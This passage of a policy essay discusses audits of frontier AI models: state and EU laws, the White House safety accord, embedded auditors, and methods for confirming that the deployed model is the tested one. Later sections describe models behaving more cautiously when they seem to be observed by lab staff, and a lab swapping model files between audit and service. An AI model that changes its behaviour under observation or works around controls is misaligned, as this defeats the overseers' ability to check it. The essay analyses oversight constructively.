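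Government institutes have more money and can use secret information, such as how real attackers work. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have both tested models before release, by agreement with the labs. A US executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine the models most capable of hacking. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The rules for the review were confidential, and in September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to President Trump asking the administration to publish them. Keeping test details secret is sensible here, but outsiders can't judge a review without knowing which models it covers or what happens when a model does badly.

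California's SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, before each release, describe their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A lab could comply by truthfully stating that no outsider was involved. The Reason Foundation also says the law's value will depend on whether California keeps its definition of a frontier model current. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the law's threshold.

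California passed two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These two laws mainly set rules for who may audit. Another California law from that month does require independent audits, but for the safety of children who use companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

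In July, Illinois went further than California or New York had by requiring developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors need proven expertise in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflicts. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, so the published audit findings will probably worry labs more.

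Under the EU code of practice, a lab gives the AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time it puts the model on the market. The code also calls for tests by qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab cannot find any. Labs choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This is the strongest power in the table, though it is of little use against open-weight models.

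*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks in the White House accord of 29 September. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

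The internal team resembles Microsoft's central security team. The main weakness of such a team is that it reports only to executives, and the board committee addresses this by giving it someone else to report to. The accord has no stated penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start up to a month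 before the minimum standards are due, so early audits may have little to measure a company against.

### Should audits be compulsory?

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made audits compulsory. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it was too broad and out of step with the pace of the technology, according to Lawfare. SB 53, which followed a year later, did not include the audit requirement.

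Supporters of binding audits say that disclosure depends too much on companies' honesty. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. This is plausible because prosecutors would otherwise learn of a broken promise mainly from a whistleblower or a disaster. The paper quotes a state-commissioned report that compares AI with the tobacco industry, where companies misled the public despite the available evidence.

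*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's SB 53 as a first step. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check. The report accepts that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation for this to work.

Others worry that compulsory audits would produce more paperwork, as critics said of the federal attestation form. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who supports outside evaluation but said it could become "a checkbox exercise". To prevent that, she wants measurement standards, a duty to fix what evaluators find, and clear rules on who is responsible. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed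 California's auditing laws because they could add to a patchwork of conflicting standards. Albergotti thinks such laws become outdated almost at once. OpenAI supported California's laws and also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make labs accept embedded outside evaluators.

The remaining objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, including outside audits, depend on groundwork the blueprint doesn't mention. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. An auditor who certified a model as safe today would have very little basis for doing so.

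But this objection applies much more to judging safety than to checking facts. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to establish whether a lab ran the tests it promised, left out any results, or let staff use a model before its tests were finished. Illinois asks mostly for an audit of this kind. Such an audit would have been useful at OpenAI, where the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about what the company's own rules required. A legislature could require factual audits now and wait before requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe.

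Payment-card assessments are a reason for caution even about this, because they also check compliance with written rules, and a company can fully comply with poor rules. Publishing the findings would let readers see when a lab had kept a promise that was too weak to matter.

### Friendly auditors

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would work inside labs and could publish their findings. This would fix the main disadvantage of outsiders, who usually arrive late and see little. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need above all to talk to staff, and that in his experience a million documents are as useless as none.

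Chiodo also fears that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks will befriend the staff and find it hard to criticise them. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact material to protect security, legal privilege or commercial secrets, although Amodei says the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

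The same closeness made Microsoft's internal advisors useful, so a lab probably cannot give embedded auditors full access without some friendships forming. It can limit the effect of those friendships by replacing the auditors regularly and having someone who has never worked at the lab check a sample of their conclusions. It could also let a third party decide on redactions, since an auditor who disagrees with one can't explain why in public without revealing the redacted information.

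An auditor who hopes to work at a lab also has a reason to go easy on it. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they show how few people have the necessary knowledge and how readily labs hire them. A waiting period before auditors could join a lab would help, but it would make auditing less attractive to the few people qualified to do it.

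Rubio-Licht describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a model similar to FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. If such a body collected fees from all labs and assigned the evaluators itself, it would copy the most promising part of the Gujarat experiment. The labs that fund it should not also control its rules. Elon Musk has proposed that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them. Few labs would want to give a competitor the access that a thorough test requires.

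### Is the tested model the one people use?

An honest, thorough audit can still cover a different model from the one the lab releases, even if no one commits fraud. After a test, the lab may train the model for another week, compress it to cut running costs, or change a filter the night before launch.

The fingerprint of the weights in annawang's proposal for a waiting period is a hash, which shows whether the weights have changed since the test. If the weights are open, anyone can download the file and check this.

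A matching hash proves less for a hosted model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same hash, although their filters differ. The auditor therefore also needs hashes of the filters, the standing instructions, and the list of tools and permissions. A mismatch shows only that something changed, because compressing a model changes its hash even if its behaviour stays almost the same.

The harder problem is that a lab could show the auditor one model file and use a different one to serve customers. Some processors can help by computing a fingerprint of the software they load and signing it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor can compare the signed fingerprint with the registered one without seeing the weights. But researchers have extracted such keys from processors they had physical access to. Labs often have physical control of their machines, so this method is better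 at catching mistakes than at catching a lab determined to cheat.

An auditor can also compare the public service's behaviour with the tested model's. Suppose the tested model gave harmful answers to 1% of a set of requests, and a later change raised this to 5%. In 300 fresh requests to the public service, the auditor should expect three harmful answers without the change and 15 with it. An auditor who reports a change at eight or more harmful answers would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time and miss a real change of this size less than 2% of the time. Rare behaviour requires far more tests. If the rate at which a model works around controls rose from one in 10,000 tasks to one in 1,000, the auditor would need roughly 10,000 tasks to detect the increase about as reliably.

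*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a statistical comparison of this kind to services that host Meta's open-weight Llama models. The answers from 11 of 31 services differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. The differences may well have been harmless, for example because a company had compressed the model, but customers would have had trouble noticing them on their own.

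The auditor should use ordinary accounts for this, so that the lab can't send the auditor's requests to a special version of the model. The model itself may also respond differently to an auditor. In August, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who seemed to be using them, even when the task was the same. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. An auditor who announces who they are may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, even if both are using the same model.

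### Tests that others can replay

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed tests of AI that others can replay. A sceptic could then repeat the test instead of deciding whether to trust the auditor.

To repeat a safety test on a language model, the second team needs the same questions, the same version of the model and its filters, the same instructions and tools, the settings that control how random the answers are, and the rules for marking them. Even then, the model will rarely produce identical text, so the team has to compare failure rates. If the first team found 20 failures in 500 attempts, the second should usually find between about 8 and 32 if it repeats the test correctly. A result of 45 would mean that something about the test or the model was different.

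Replay can expose a false or careless report, but it can't make up for a badly designed test. Two teams that run the same weak test will agree that the model passed. Replay also conflicts with the need to keep test questions secret, because a lab could train its next model on published questions, and some questions about weapons are too dangerous to publish. An auditor could publish a hash of the questions before testing and give the questions to a few government institutes, which could then confirm that nobody had changed the test after seeing the results.

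The lab would also have to keep the tested version, including its filters, available after replacing it. Otherwise, someone who later doubted a result might be unable to repeat the test on the same version.
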